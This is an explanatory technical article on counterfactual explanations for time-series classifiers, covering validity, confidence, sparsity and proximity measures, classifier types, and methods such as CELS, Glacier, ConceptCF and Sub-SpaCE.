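# Counterfactual explanations for time-series classifiers: validity, sparsity and turning feature changes back into a series

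## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what time-series classifiers read

A counterfactual explanation of a time-series classifier is an edited copy of one input series that the classifier puts in a different class from the original. It shows how the original would have had to differ for the prediction to change. Researchers build these explanations for classifiers in medicine, finance and industrial monitoring. People who act on predictions in these fields often want a reason for them, and the most accurate classifiers are too complicated to inspect directly.

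A time series is an ordered sequence of values, usually recorded at regular intervals. In an electrocardiogram, for example, an electrode on the patient's skin measures a voltage many times a second, and one heartbeat might span 140 values. Each electrode produces one such sequence, called a channel. A series with one channel is univariate, and a series with several channels aligned in time is multivariate. A classifier is a program that takes a series and returns one label from a fixed list, here "normal" or "abnormal", after training on heartbeats that cardiologists have labelled. Many classifiers first compute a class probability for each label, such as 0.9 for abnormal and 0.1 for normal, then predict the label with the highest one.

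Suppose a classifier labels a patient's heartbeat abnormal. A counterfactual is a nearly identical heartbeat that the same classifier labels normal. For example, the wave after the main spike might point downwards in the original and upwards in the counterfactual, while everything else matches. A doctor can overlay the two curves to see something the prediction depended on. A useful counterfactual must flip the prediction (validity), change little (proximity and sparsity) and look like a heartbeat that an electrode could have recorded (plausibility).

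The edited heartbeat is evidence about the classifier, not about the heart. If the classifier relies on a quirk of the recording equipment, the counterfactual may well simply remove that quirk. This is useful to know, but it is no guide to treatment.

### The general objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the definition from which most later work starts. They had automated decisions about people in mind, and their opening example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan at £45,000. Among all the changes that would alter a decision they look for the smallest, which they describe, in a phrase from philosophy, as the closest possible world with a different outcome. As a computation, the search takes this form:

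minimise over x', maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here x is the original series, the patient's heartbeat, and x' is the candidate, whose values the search may change. The function f is the trained classifier, reduced to a single output such as the probability of "normal", and y' is the target output, for example 0.6. The squared difference between f(x') and y' is the prediction loss, which is zero when the two are equal. The function d measures how far the candidate lies from the original, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily the prediction loss counts relative to that distance. The search works much like training a network, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights inside f, which stay fixed.

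In this formula λ multiplies the prediction loss, so a larger λ pulls the solution closer to the target. Suppose a series is reduced to one number, the height of a single spike, and x = 0.9. The classifier's output equals that height, the target is 0.5, and the distance is the absolute difference. With λ at 1 the minimum is the original itself, because any move adds more to the distance than it takes off the prediction loss. With λ at 5 the minimum is at 0.6, and with λ at 50 it is at 0.51. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. They also start the search from several random points, because it can get stuck in a poor solution, and the different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

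They suggest defining d as the sum over the input variables k of |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the training examples' distances from the median value of variable k. For a heartbeat, variable k can be the voltage at the k-th time point. A change in voltage then adds less to d at a time point where the recordings vary widely than at one where they nearly all agree. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares also favours solutions in which most values stay exactly as they were.

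They showed the effect of this choice of distance by training a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they searched for a counterfactual that would give an average prediction. With plain squared distances, and with race restricted to its two permitted values, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6 and another's had 8.4. With the weighted absolute differences, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead. Race also changed for the two black students in the sample, which showed that the network depended on it.

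Attacks on image classifiers use almost the same search. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to see, that makes the classifier assign it to another class. Wachter and colleagues regard it as a counterfactual under another name. They suggest informally that such images fool a classifier because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual has to come from a *possible* world as well as a close one, and the formula above has no term for whether the world is possible.

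A counterfactual can also be found without optimisation. The nearest unlike neighbour of x is the training series closest to x among those of another class. For the abnormal heartbeat, it is the most similar heartbeat in the training data labelled "normal". It is a real recording, so it is plausible. It is a valid counterfactual if the classifier also classifies it as normal, which is not guaranteed because a classifier can misclassify its own training data. However, it usually differs from x along its whole length, so many methods draw on it to make smaller edits to x.

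### How a counterfactual differs from a heat map

The more familiar way to explain a time-series classifier is a saliency map, a heat map that colours each time point by how much it contributed to the prediction. In *MASCOTS*, Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues (2025) contrast feature importance, which ranks parts of the input, with a counterfactual, which indicates what must change in this instance to get a different result. If a heat map of the abnormal heartbeat coloured the wave after the spike red, the doctor would learn where to look, but not whether the wave is too deep, too late or too wide, or how much it would have to change to get a different output.

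A counterfactual shows one way to reach another class, but there may be others that change parts of the series it leaves alone. A stretch of heartbeat that it doesn't change may therefore still matter to the classifier. Wachter and colleagues make this point about race. A counterfactual that changes race proves that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant. Several methods combine counterfactuals with saliency maps, computing the map first to decide where to edit the series.

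### The archives

Nearly all experiments use two public collections. The UCR archive (University of California, Riverside) holds 128 datasets of univariate series, and the UEA archive (University of East Anglia) holds 30 of multivariate series. The data include heartbeats (ECG5000), automotive sensor readings (FordA), spoken Arabic digits, and outlines of objects in images, converted into sequences. Comparisons of classifiers usually use 112 UCR datasets in which all series have the same length. The archives' joint repository is still growing. Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, found 143 univariate problems in it in May 2026.

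Some of the datasets are very small, and a few are flawed. Henderson and Fulcher point out that, because of a normalisation mistake in ECG200, another set of heartbeats, the sum of the squared values separates the two classes perfectly. A classifier could therefore use this sum alone and ignore the shape of the heartbeat. A faithful counterfactual for that classifier could be the same heartbeat at a slightly different scale.

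### Networks that read the raw series

Time-series classifiers differ in how they process the 140 numbers before assigning a class, and this determines which counterfactual methods can work on them. Neural networks take the raw values as input. Most use convolution, in which the network slides a short list of weights, called a kernel, along the series. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the corresponding values and adds the products. With the kernel (−1, 0, 1), the result is large wherever the series rises steeply. Training adjusts the weights so that the kernels respond to patterns that distinguish the classes.

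*Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026) lists fully convolutional networks (FCNs), ResNets and InceptionTime among the successful designs. InceptionTime consists of five networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each network applies kernels of several lengths in parallel to detect both short and long patterns, averages the responses over the whole series, and converts these averages into class probabilities.

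Every step in such a network is smooth enough to differentiate. The gradient of the output with respect to the input gives how fast, and in which direction, a small change in voltage at each time point would move the probability of "normal". A search can use this gradient to minimise the objective of Wachter and colleagues with little computation.

### Pipelines that compute features first

Other classifiers compute derived features, which are numbers that summarise the series, and pass only these to a tabular classifier, which works on rows and columns like a spreadsheet's. The feature map φ turns a series x into its feature vector φ(x). Middlehurst and Bagnall (2022), in *The FreshPRINCE*, distinguish these series-to-vector transforms, which can discard time order, from series-to-series transforms, such as converting the series to the frequency domain.

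The best-known general feature sets are large catalogues of statistics. The software package hctsa computes more than 7,700, among them correlations between neighbouring values, measures of entropy and parameters of forecasting models. Its creators later made catch22, which keeps only 22 of them. They first dropped every feature that was sensitive to the mean or variance of the series, so adding a constant voltage to the whole heartbeat changes none of the 22. They then tested how well the remaining features told classes apart on the UCR datasets, grouped the good performers into 22 clusters of similar features and took one from each. The package tsfresh computes 783 features, many of them frequency coefficients. The differences between such sets matter less than one would expect from their sizes. When Henderson and Fulcher compared six of them and three simple baselines on 124 problems,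 85.3% of the pairwise comparisons ended in a tie.

Shapelets give features that are easier to visualize. A shapelet is a short subsequence of a training series, such as a downward wave of a certain form, whose presence or absence helps to tell the classes apart. To compute its feature, the program slides the shapelet along the series, rescales each window to a common mean and spread, measures the distance between the window and the shapelet, and keeps the smallest distance. A small value means that the series contains something similar to the shapelet.

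Some classifiers count patterns instead of measuring the distance between series. They cut a series into overlapping windows, translate each window into a short word such as DAAC, and count how often each word occurs. Each letter stands for a range of values or of frequency coefficients. The method is borrowed directly from text analysis, where word counts can represent a document.

ROCKET slides 10,000 random, untrained kernels along the series. For each kernel, it records the highest response and the proportion of positions with a positive response, which gives 20,000 features.

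*RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) shows why one would convert a series to features before classifying it. It tests TabPFN, a strong tabular classifier pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, on series of random noise in which one class also contains a short triangular pulse at a random position. A person can see the pulse easily. With the 500 raw values as columns, TabPFN scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, because the pulse lands in different columns each time. With features from 1,000 random kernels, it scored close to 1.00, because a kernel's highest response is the same wherever the pulse occurs.

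The feature that makes the classifier accurate here does not include the position of the pulse. Turning an edited feature back into a series requires getting that position from another source, and an arbitrary set of edited feature values may not correspond to any series.

### Hybrid ensembles

The most accurate classifiers combine several kinds of feature. HIVE-COTE 2 pools the probabilities of four complex classifiers, which respectively use shapelet distances, pattern counts, statistics of randomly chosen intervals, and ROCKET features. MultiRocket-Hydra combines an extended set of ROCKET features with counts of how often each kernel in a group responds most strongly. Płudowski and colleagues call both hybrid ensembles, but *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) classifies MultiRocket-Hydra as a convolution-based pipeline because it ends in a single linear classifier.

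Płudowski and colleagues note that gradients are hard or impossible to obtain for such models. A decision tree compares a feature with a threshold, and a slight change in the heartbeat usually doesn't change the result of any comparison. A count of words or of winning kernels also stays constant under slight changes, then jumps when the change is large enough. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide a search. Explaining these classifiers calls for model-agnostic methods, which need only the classifier's outputs.

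Middlehurst and colleagues observe that MultiRocket-Hydra and several related pipelines output only 0 or 1, with no probabilities in between. During a counterfactual search, a candidate that is almost classified as "normal" therefore gets the same output as one that has made no progress. HIVE-COTE 2 has no usable gradient, but it does return informative probabilities.

The following accuracies come from Middlehurst and colleagues, who averaged each over 30 random splits of the 112 UCR datasets.

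| Classifier | What the decision rests on | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping (an older benchmark) | Distance to whole training series | 0.756 |
| catch22 with a random forest | 22 statistics | 0.795 |
| FreshPRINCE (tsfresh with a rotation forest) | Nearly 800 statistics | 0.855 |
| Shapelet Transform Classifier | Shapelet distances | 0.864 |
| InceptionTime | Raw values, through learned kernels | 0.874 |
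| WEASEL 2.0 | Pattern counts | 0.874 |
| MultiRocket-Hydra | Responses and counts of random kernels | 0.884 |
| HIVE-COTE 2 | Four kinds of feature together | 0.891 |

*CADENCE* (September 2026), a comparison on 109 UCR datasets, still ranks HIVE-COTE 2 first, with a score of 0.8895. HIVE-COTE 2 needs more than 300 hours to train on the whole archive, but O'Rourke and colleagues matched its mean accuracy of 0.900 on 92 datasets by passing random-kernel features to TabPFN, with no training on the target data and a median running time of 30 seconds per split. They also tried three time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections, as feature extractors. All three did significantly worse than random kernels with the same classifier. Networks that read the raw series are therefore unlikely to replace derived features soon, and a counterfactual method that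 requires gradients excludes many of the classifiers that practitioners have most reason to use.

### Six families of method

Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, surveyed the methods that have grown up around these classifiers and sorted them by how they produce the edited series. They also released CFTS, an open-source library that implements representatives of every family behind a common interface and scores their results with the same measures, since papers in the field have tended to report different ones. Their six families are these:

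- Optimisation-based methods adjust the series directly to lower an objective like that of Wachter and colleagues, with gradients or an approximation to them.
- Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate series, mutate and recombine them over many generations, and return several alternatives, at a cost that can reach hours per explanation.
- Instance-based methods start from recorded examples, as Native Guide does when it copies an influential stretch of the nearest unlike neighbour into x.
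- Latent-space methods compress the series to a short code with an autoencoder or a similar network, search among the codes, and decode the result.
- Segment-based methods confine the edit to contiguous stretches, such as places that match a shapelet or look anomalous.
- Hybrid methods combine these ingredients, for example a generative network with shapelets.

A method can fit more than one family. Schlegel and Seidl class CoMTE, a method for multivariate series, as optimisation-based because it searches for the smallest set of channels to change. Płudowski and colleagues discuss it among the neighbour-based methods because the replacement values for those channels come from training series. CFTS has no method based on reinforcement learning so far. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026), from November, uses reinforcement learning to train a network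 once to propose edits, using only the classifier's predictions, so that explaining a new series no longer requires a new search.

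## Validity: whether the prediction has really changed

A counterfactual x' of a series x is valid if the classifier f assigns it a different class from x (f(x') ≠ f(x)). If the user has requested a particular class, the test is stricter, and f(x') must equal that class. The two tests always agree when there are only two classes, such as "normal" and "abnormal", but they can differ when there are more. Suppose a classifier sorts heartbeats into five rhythms and a doctor asks what would have made an abnormal heartbeat normal. An edit that changes the prediction to another abnormal rhythm passes the first test but fails the second.

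Both tests compare the classifier's prediction for x' with its prediction for x, not with the label a cardiologist gave x, so a counterfactual can be valid even if the original prediction was wrong.

Researchers score a method by the share of test series for which it produces a valid counterfactual. Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024) call this the flip rate in *Info-CELS*. Their method targets the class with the second-highest probability, but their flip rate counts any change of label. With more than two classes, it may therefore overstate how often the method reaches that class.

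Validity also depends on the denominator. Suppose a method returns a series for 80 of 100 heartbeats, and the classifier's prediction changes for 76 of them. Validity is 95% if we count only the returned series, but 76% if we count all 100 heartbeats. Schlegel and Seidl note that many papers report rates near 100% for the cases in which a method finds a counterfactual.

### Bare flips and confident flips

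With two classes, the label flips when the probability of "normal" passes 0.5, so a heartbeat at 0.51 is as valid as one at 0.99. With three classes, a label can win with slightly more than a third. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the counterfactual's class, and some comparisons, such as *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), list it separately from validity.

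In *M-CELS*, Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024) measure validity by the probability of the target class, without separating this from whether the predicted label changed. They judge the counterfactuals from ALIBI, an implementation of the search by Wachter and colleagues, to be invalid because this probability averages less than 50%. But their datasets have between 4 and 25 classes. With 25 classes, the predicted class can have a probability far below 50%, so the average doesn't show how many series changed to the target class.

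Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, show that a method can flip every label while leaving the classifier barely confident in the new ones. They compared their own method, which edits components of a series such as its trend and scale, with five others on five datasets. TSEvo, an evolutionary method, flipped every label, but its average confidence was 0.500 on all three two-class datasets and 0.336 on CBF, a simulated dataset with three classes. These are about the lowest values at which a classifier can still predict the new label. Glacier, which searches among the codes of an autoencoder, also flipped every label, with an average confidence between 0.925 and 0.992.

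Even when a counterfactual changes the predicted class, a little sensor noise may undo the change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) proposes testing for this by adding random noise to the original and to the counterfactual, classifying both again, and measuring how often the predictions change.

The usual definition of a counterfactual, the closest series in another class, also leads to bare flips, because that series lies right at the boundary between the classes, where the classifier is least confident. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) introduced Native Guide, which adapts an existing series of another class. In the M-CELS experiments, it stops when the probability of the new class is just past 50%. Requiring a probability of, say, 0.8 usually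 means moving further from the original. However, low confidence does not guarantee a small change. On the heartbeats of ECG200, TSEvo's counterfactuals were more than five times as far from the originals as those of the Wachter search, which had a higher confidence of 0.899.

### A penalty, or a real series to start from

Wachter and colleagues' objective penalises the wrong output but doesn't rule it out, so the search can end without flipping the predicted label if λ is too small or the search gets stuck. In the Info-CELS experiments, ALIBI's flip rate ranged from 69% on Plane, which has seven classes, to 100% on BirdChicken. In Jutte and colleagues' experiments, the Wachter search flipped every label on four datasets but failed on two of the 28 test series in Coffee, a flip rate of 92.9%.

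The alternative is to start from a series that the classifier already puts in another class and never accept anything worse. ConceptCF does this with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of 50 candidates for up to 100 generations. The argument that it always returns a valid counterfactual has four steps:

1. The first population contains the nearest unlike neighbour of x, unaltered, along with mutated copies of it. At least one candidate is therefore valid.
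2. Each candidate's score falls with low confidence, distance from x, the number of changed components and implausibility. It falls by a further amount β if the prediction is still the original one. The weights on the other terms are between 0.2 and 0.6, and β is 100, so an invalid candidate scores below the neighbour unless the neighbour's own penalties come near 100.
3. The algorithm copies the two best candidates unchanged into the next generation, so the best score never falls.
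4. The best candidate at the end therefore scores at least as well as the neighbour. No invalid candidate does, so the best candidate is valid.

For a requested class, the algorithm starts from the nearest neighbour in that class instead.

The first step holds only if the method chooses the neighbour by the class the classifier predicts for it, not by its label in the dataset. ConceptCF stores each candidate as a set of components, so the argument also requires these components to add up exactly to the original recording. The guarantee covers only validity, and in the worst case the user gets the unaltered neighbour.

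### CELS and Info-CELS: flips lost after the search

CELS, a method from 2023, also borrows from the nearest unlike neighbour, but many of its counterfactuals don't flip. It learns a saliency map θ, with one weight between 0 and 1 for each time point t, and uses the map to blend the two series:

x'_t = (1 − θ_t) · x_t + θ_t · nun_t

Here nun is the neighbour. Where θ_t is 0 the original value stays, and where it is 1 the neighbour's value replaces it. The weights start at random, and gradient steps adjust them to minimise this loss:

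λ · (1 − P(z' | x')) + mean of θ_t + mean of (θ_t − θ_{t+1})²

P(z' | x') is the probability of the target class z'. The first term favours changing the prediction to z', the second keeps the weights small so that few points change, and the third keeps neighbouring weights similar so that the changed points form connected stretches.

After the search, CELS rounds weights above a threshold to 1 and all others to 0, then blends the series again. Suppose the voltage at one time point is 0.2 in the original and 1.0 in the neighbour, and the threshold is 0.5. A weight of 0.4 gives a blended value of 0.52, which rounding changes back to 0.2. A weight of 0.6 gives 0.68, which rounding changes to 1.0. Because the search optimised the series before rounding, the classifier can still assign the rounded series that the user receives to the original class.

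Info-CELS leaves out the rounding and returns the blended series. Li and colleagues compared the two versions on the same fully convolutional networks:

| Dataset (classes) | Flip rate, CELS | Flip rate, Info-CELS | Target probability, CELS | Target probability, Info-CELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (2) | 0.786 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| GunPoint (2) | 0.680 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| ECG200 (2) | 0.820 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
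| TwoLeadECG (2) | 0.600 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| CBF (3) | 0.710 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| BirdChicken (2) | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Plane (7) | 0.570 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Removing the rounding also lowered sparsity, which here means the share of time points left unchanged (higher is better). Rounding had reset every point with a small weight to its original value. Without it, each of those points moves a little, and Info-CELS leaves fewer points unchanged than CELS or Native Guide.

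Some of the changes to the series probably raised the classifier's confidence without being needed for validity. The experiments used λ = 1, but on Coffee λ = 0.3 already flipped every series, with a target probability of about 0.8. Raising λ further increased the probability, but also the distance and the number of changed points.

M-CELS, the version for multivariate series, learns a weight for every time point in every channel, then sets weights of 0.5 or less to zero and keeps the larger ones unchanged. In the paper that introduced it, M-CELS had the highest target probability and the highest sparsity of the four methods compared. But when Płudowski and colleagues applied it to InceptionTime on univariate data, only about 11% of its counterfactuals changed the prediction, even after they improved validity by switching off the loss terms that keep the weights small and smooth.

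Counterfactuals that fail to flip the prediction also distort the other scores. ALIBI had the smallest distances in the M-CELS comparison, but a method that returned x unchanged would have a distance of zero and perfect sparsity. Distance and sparsity are only comparable between methods if the averages leave out the series whose predictions didn't flip.

### Why reported rates are hard to compare

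Glacier shows how far results for one method can diverge. Wang et al. (2024), in *Glacier*, tested it on 40 UCR datasets and found its validity comparable to that of the best of three competitors. Two later studies used it as a baseline:

| | Płudowski and colleagues | Jutte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of Glacier | About 41–44% | 100% |
| Classifier | InceptionTime | Fully convolutional network |
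| Data | Six univariate UCR datasets | Four univariate UCR datasets and one accelerometer axis |
| Version | "Uniform" variant with a convolutional autoencoder | Version from the CFTS library, adapted to include an autoencoder |
| Limits and stopping | Cap of 20 iterations for their own method, MASCOTS; no figure for Glacier | Early stopping disabled, otherwise library defaults |

The choice of datasets is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. Both studies include Coffee and GunPoint. If Glacier had reached 100% on these two in the earlier study as well, its average of 44% over six datasets would mean an average of only 16% on the other four.

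Stopping the search as soon as the prediction flips lowers confidence but can't lower validity. Validity can fall if the search stops after a fixed number of steps or when progress stalls, because it may end before the prediction flips. Glacier's other results in the later study are consistent with disabling early stopping. Its confidence was very high, but its distances were the largest of the six methods on four of the five datasets.

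Glacier has more than one implementation. tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.glacier* contains a simplified version that edits the series directly, without an autoencoder. By default, this version stops when the target probability reaches 0.5 or after 300 iterations.

Results for the same method can differ even when the classifiers are of the same type. Native Guide flipped 56% of the CBF series in the Info-CELS experiments and 100% in the experiments by Jutte and colleagues, although both used a fully convolutional network of the same design. Li and colleagues attribute Native Guide's poor results with more than two classes to the class activation maps, the heat maps it uses to choose which stretch to replace. But replacing the whole series would produce the neighbour itself, which the classifier normally puts in another class. The 56% may therefore be due more to when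 that implementation stopped replacing values than to the method itself.

A validity rate depends on the method, implementation, classifier, data and search budget. It is reasonable to rank methods within one of these studies, but we learn almost nothing about Glacier's reliability by comparing the 41–44% from one with the 100% from the other.

### When the classifier is often wrong

Some of the classifiers that Płudowski and colleagues explained were inaccurate. InceptionTime's accuracy was 24% on Cricket, which has 12 classes, and 30% on Epilepsy, which has four. Random guessing among four equally common classes would give 25%. Both datasets are multivariate, and the study did not run Glacier on any of its multivariate datasets.

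About three quarters of the classifier's predictions on Cricket are wrong, so a counterfactual will often start from a wrong prediction and may even change it to the series' true class. These counterfactuals may still help an engineer find out what went wrong in training, but they can't show what distinguishes the classes, because the classifier has barely learned to tell them apart.

The flip rate doesn't reflect any of this. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing datasets on which good classifiers do well. Where that isn't possible, it would help to report accuracy alongside validity and to score the counterfactuals for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

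### Valid changes too small to mean anything

An accurate classifier can also have valid counterfactuals that explain very little. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each of a heartbeat's 140 voltages by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, add the results and convert the sum to a probability of "normal". If the sum is −0.35, the probability is 0.41. Moving each voltage by 0.05 in the direction that raises the sum adds 140 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.7 to it, which increases the probability to 0.59 and flips the label. But if the main spike is several units high, the two curves will look almost identical to a doctor who overlays them.

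This is an adversarial example, and it meets the definition of validity. Requiring more confidence doesn't exclude such examples, because moving each voltage by 0.2 instead of 0.05 raises the probability to 0.92, and the change is still small compared with the spike.

Real results can have the same profile. In the study by Jutte and colleagues, the Wachter search on GunPoint changed every time point, typically by about 4% of the data's standard deviation, and reached an average confidence of 0.88. One would expect this result from adversarial edits, though it doesn't prove that the edits were adversarial. Płudowski and colleagues say that the small changes M-CELS and Glacier made to a TwoLeadECG heartbeat may be adversarial. They cap their own method at 20 iterations partly because a long enough series of edits may flip the label by accident.

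An adversarial flip shows that the classifier is brittle, which its developers should want to know, but it doesn't show a doctor which feature of the heartbeat mattered. A stricter test of the label can't distinguish such a flip from a counterfactual that does, because the two differ in the series itself.

### Checking the finished series

Methods that edit derived features can fail on validity in an additional way, because the series they build may not have the edited feature values. Suppose a random forest classifies heartbeats from 22 statistics, and lowering one of them from 0.8 to 0.5 flips its output. The method still has to build a heartbeat to match, and that heartbeat may have slightly different statistics, with the edited one at 0.6 and several others shifted. Validity therefore depends on g(φ(x')), the prediction recomputed from the finished series x', where g is the forest and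 φ is the feature map.

The check also has to use the original classifier. MASCOTS chooses its edits with a surrogate, a simpler model trained on pattern counts to imitate the classifier. On the Cricket dataset, the surrogate agreed with the classifier, InceptionTime, on only 60% of the series, so a change in the surrogate's prediction would have been weak evidence that InceptionTime's had changed. MASCOTS therefore runs the original classifier on the series after every edit, and stops when the label changes or it reaches the iteration limit.

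A library's "validity" field may not show whether the classifier's prediction has changed. For Glacier, tscf-eval computes this field from probabilities that it has smoothed to make the search easier, and stores the classifier's actual prediction in a separate field. A flip rate should use the actual prediction.

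## Sparsity and proximity: what counts as a small change

There are two ways to measure how much a counterfactual changes a series. Proximity is the distance between the original series x and the counterfactual x'. Sparsity is how few units the edit changes. The unit is usually a time point, although it can also be a segment, a channel or, for Jutte and colleagues, a component such as the trend. Four measures are common:

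- L1 is the sum of the absolute differences |x_t − x'_t| over all time points t.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L∞ is the largest single difference.
- L0 is the number of time points at which x and x' differ.

The first three measure proximity and L0 measures sparsity. Low values are good for all four.

### A small shift everywhere or a large change at one point

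Suppose either of two edits to the series x = (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) flips the prediction. The first adds 0.1 to every value. The second lowers the spike at the fourth time point from 3 to 2.5 and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Every value raised by 0.1 | Spike lowered by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| L0 | 8 | 1 |

The shift is the smaller change by L2, but the lowered spike is smaller by L0 and L1. It is smaller by L1 only because the spike moved so little. If the second edit had lowered the spike to 2, its L1 would be 1.0 and the shift would be smaller by that measure too.

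L2 favours a small shift across the whole series because squaring makes small differences much smaller. A difference of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares. If an edit spreads a total change S evenly over n points, its L1 is S but its L2 is only S/√n, so the advantage grows with the length of the series. Moving all 140 voltages of a heartbeat by 0.05 gives an L1 of 7 but an L2 of 0.59, which is less than the L2 of moving a single voltage by 0.6. A search that minimises L2 therefore tends to move every point a little.

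Schlegel and Seidl saw this contrast in their experiments. Evolutionary methods altered as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation sometimes altered more than 70% of the time points by very small amounts. They suggest that users may prefer a slightly larger change confined to one place.

All four measures compare values at the same time point, so if a wave arrives slightly later in x' than in x, the whole wave counts as changed. Dynamic time warping (DTW) penalizes such shifts less, because it aligns the two series by letting one time point match several others, then adds up the remaining differences. Switching to DTW can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) compares a new method with M-CELS on TwoLeadECG, where the new method changed the predicted class of every series and M-CELS changed 97%. The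 M-CELS counterfactuals were closer to the originals by L2 (0.119 against 0.214), but much further away by DTW (0.302 against 0.016).

### Opposite conventions for the same words

A low sparsity score is good in some papers and bad in others. *TriShGAN* (2025) counts the modified values, so lower is better, while *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) uses the share of features left unchanged, so higher is better. An edit that changes 10% of a series scores 0.1 if the paper reports the share changed and 0.9 if it reports the share unchanged. Proximity scores have the same problem, because *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* negates the distance for continuous features, which makes higher values better.

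Papers use both "high sparsity" and "low sparsity" as praise for methods that change few values. M-CELS, for example, had the highest sparsity in the paper that introduced it, whereas *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* notes that it generally has low sparsity.

*Explainable time series tweaking via irreversible and reversible temporal transformations* (Karlsson, Rebane and colleagues, 2018) defines "compactness" inconsistently. The formula counts the time points that stay the same, but the text says a score of 1 means that the entire series has changed. In the results, replacing x with its nearest neighbour from the other class scores 0.9999 on average, so the reported figures must be the share of time points changed. In other papers too, the score of a method that replaces the whole series shows which end of the scale means the most change.

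### Why methods count segments

L0 counts the changed points regardless of where they lie. Suppose an edit changes 14 of a heartbeat's 140 voltage readings. If the 14 points are adjacent, a doctor sees one wave with a different shape and can name it, but if they are scattered, the doctor sees 14 jags that don't correspond to any event in the heartbeat. The meaning of a point in a time series also depends largely on its neighbours. For instance, lowering only the highest point of a broad peak can turn one peak into two.

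Many methods therefore try to keep the number of contiguous changed segments low, a property called contiguity. This number is informative only alongside the share of points changed, because an edit that replaces the whole series counts as just one segment.

Schlegel and Seidl point out that methods that change only contiguous segments may find no valid counterfactual when the classifier's prediction depends on a subtle trend across the whole series.

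### Why finding the fewest changes is hard

Karlsson and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of changes that flips the prediction of an ensemble of decision trees. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time, and none exists unless P = NP.

The proof starts from a variant of a problem called Hitting Set, which is already known to be NP-hard. Given a collection of sets and a number k, the question is whether some k elements "hit" at least half of the sets, where an element hits every set that contains it. Karlsson and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a classifier and a series:

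1. The series has one time point for each element. Its values can only be 0 or 1, and all of them start at 0.
2. The ensemble has one tree for each set. The tree checks the time points in its set and votes for class 1 if at least one of them holds a 1. Otherwise it votes for class 0.
3. At the start, every tree votes for class 0. Changing one time point to 1 switches the vote of every tree whose set contains that point.
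4. The prediction becomes class 1 once at least half of the trees have switched. So k changes can flip the prediction exactly when k elements can hit at least half of the sets.

A fast method for finding the fewest changes would therefore also solve the Hitting Set variant quickly. Real series and tree ensembles are more complicated, but they include this simple case, so the general problem is at least as hard. Neural networks can compute the same votes, so the argument applies to them too.

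A greedy search, which makes the most helpful change at each step, can change more points than necessary. Suppose there are 11 trees, so six must switch. Changing point P switches trees 1, 2, 4 and 5. Point Q switches trees 1, 2 and 3, and point R switches trees 4, 5 and 6. Each of the other five trees depends on a point of its own. The greedy search starts with P, which switches four trees, and then needs two more changes because every remaining point adds only one tree. Changing Q and R instead would switch six trees with two changes rather than three.

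The searches in use are mostly greedy or evolutionary, so the number of changed points they report is only an upper limit on the minimum needed. If a method changes a heartbeat's predicted class by altering 15 points, a much smaller edit that the search never tried may also work. A difference in sparsity between two methods therefore reflects how they search and doesn't show how many points must change to alter the classifier's prediction.

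NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a restricted version of the problem can still be solved exactly. A method that may copy any set of points from one fixed neighbour into a series of 140 points has 2^140 possible edits, far too many to test. Restricting it to one contiguous run leaves 9,870, all of which a computer can test.

### Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE

*Multi-SpaCE* (Refoyo and Luengo, 2025) and its predecessor Sub-SpaCE allow several runs of any length. Both search only for a binary mask with one entry per time point. As in CELS, a 1 takes the value from the nearest unlike neighbour and a 0 keeps the original value, but the mask has no intermediate values, so no later rounding step can undo the change of class.

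Sub-SpaCE handles univariate series. For a series of n time points, it gives each mask a single score:

α · P(target) − β · (points changed / n) − η · (segments / (n/2))^0.25 − λ · (rise in outlier score) − ν · (1 if the prediction is wrong, otherwise 0)

The target is the neighbour's class, and P(target) is its probability. The outlier score comes from an autoencoder and measures how unusual the series looks. ν is large enough to rule out masks that don't reach the target. The exponent 0.25 makes the penalty rise fastest over the first few segments. With 140 time points, the segment term is 0.35 for one segment. A second segment adds 0.065, and an eleventh adds 0.015.

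A genetic algorithm looks for the mask with the highest score. Its mutations lengthen or shorten existing runs at their ends instead of switching random points on and off, which keeps the edits contiguous.

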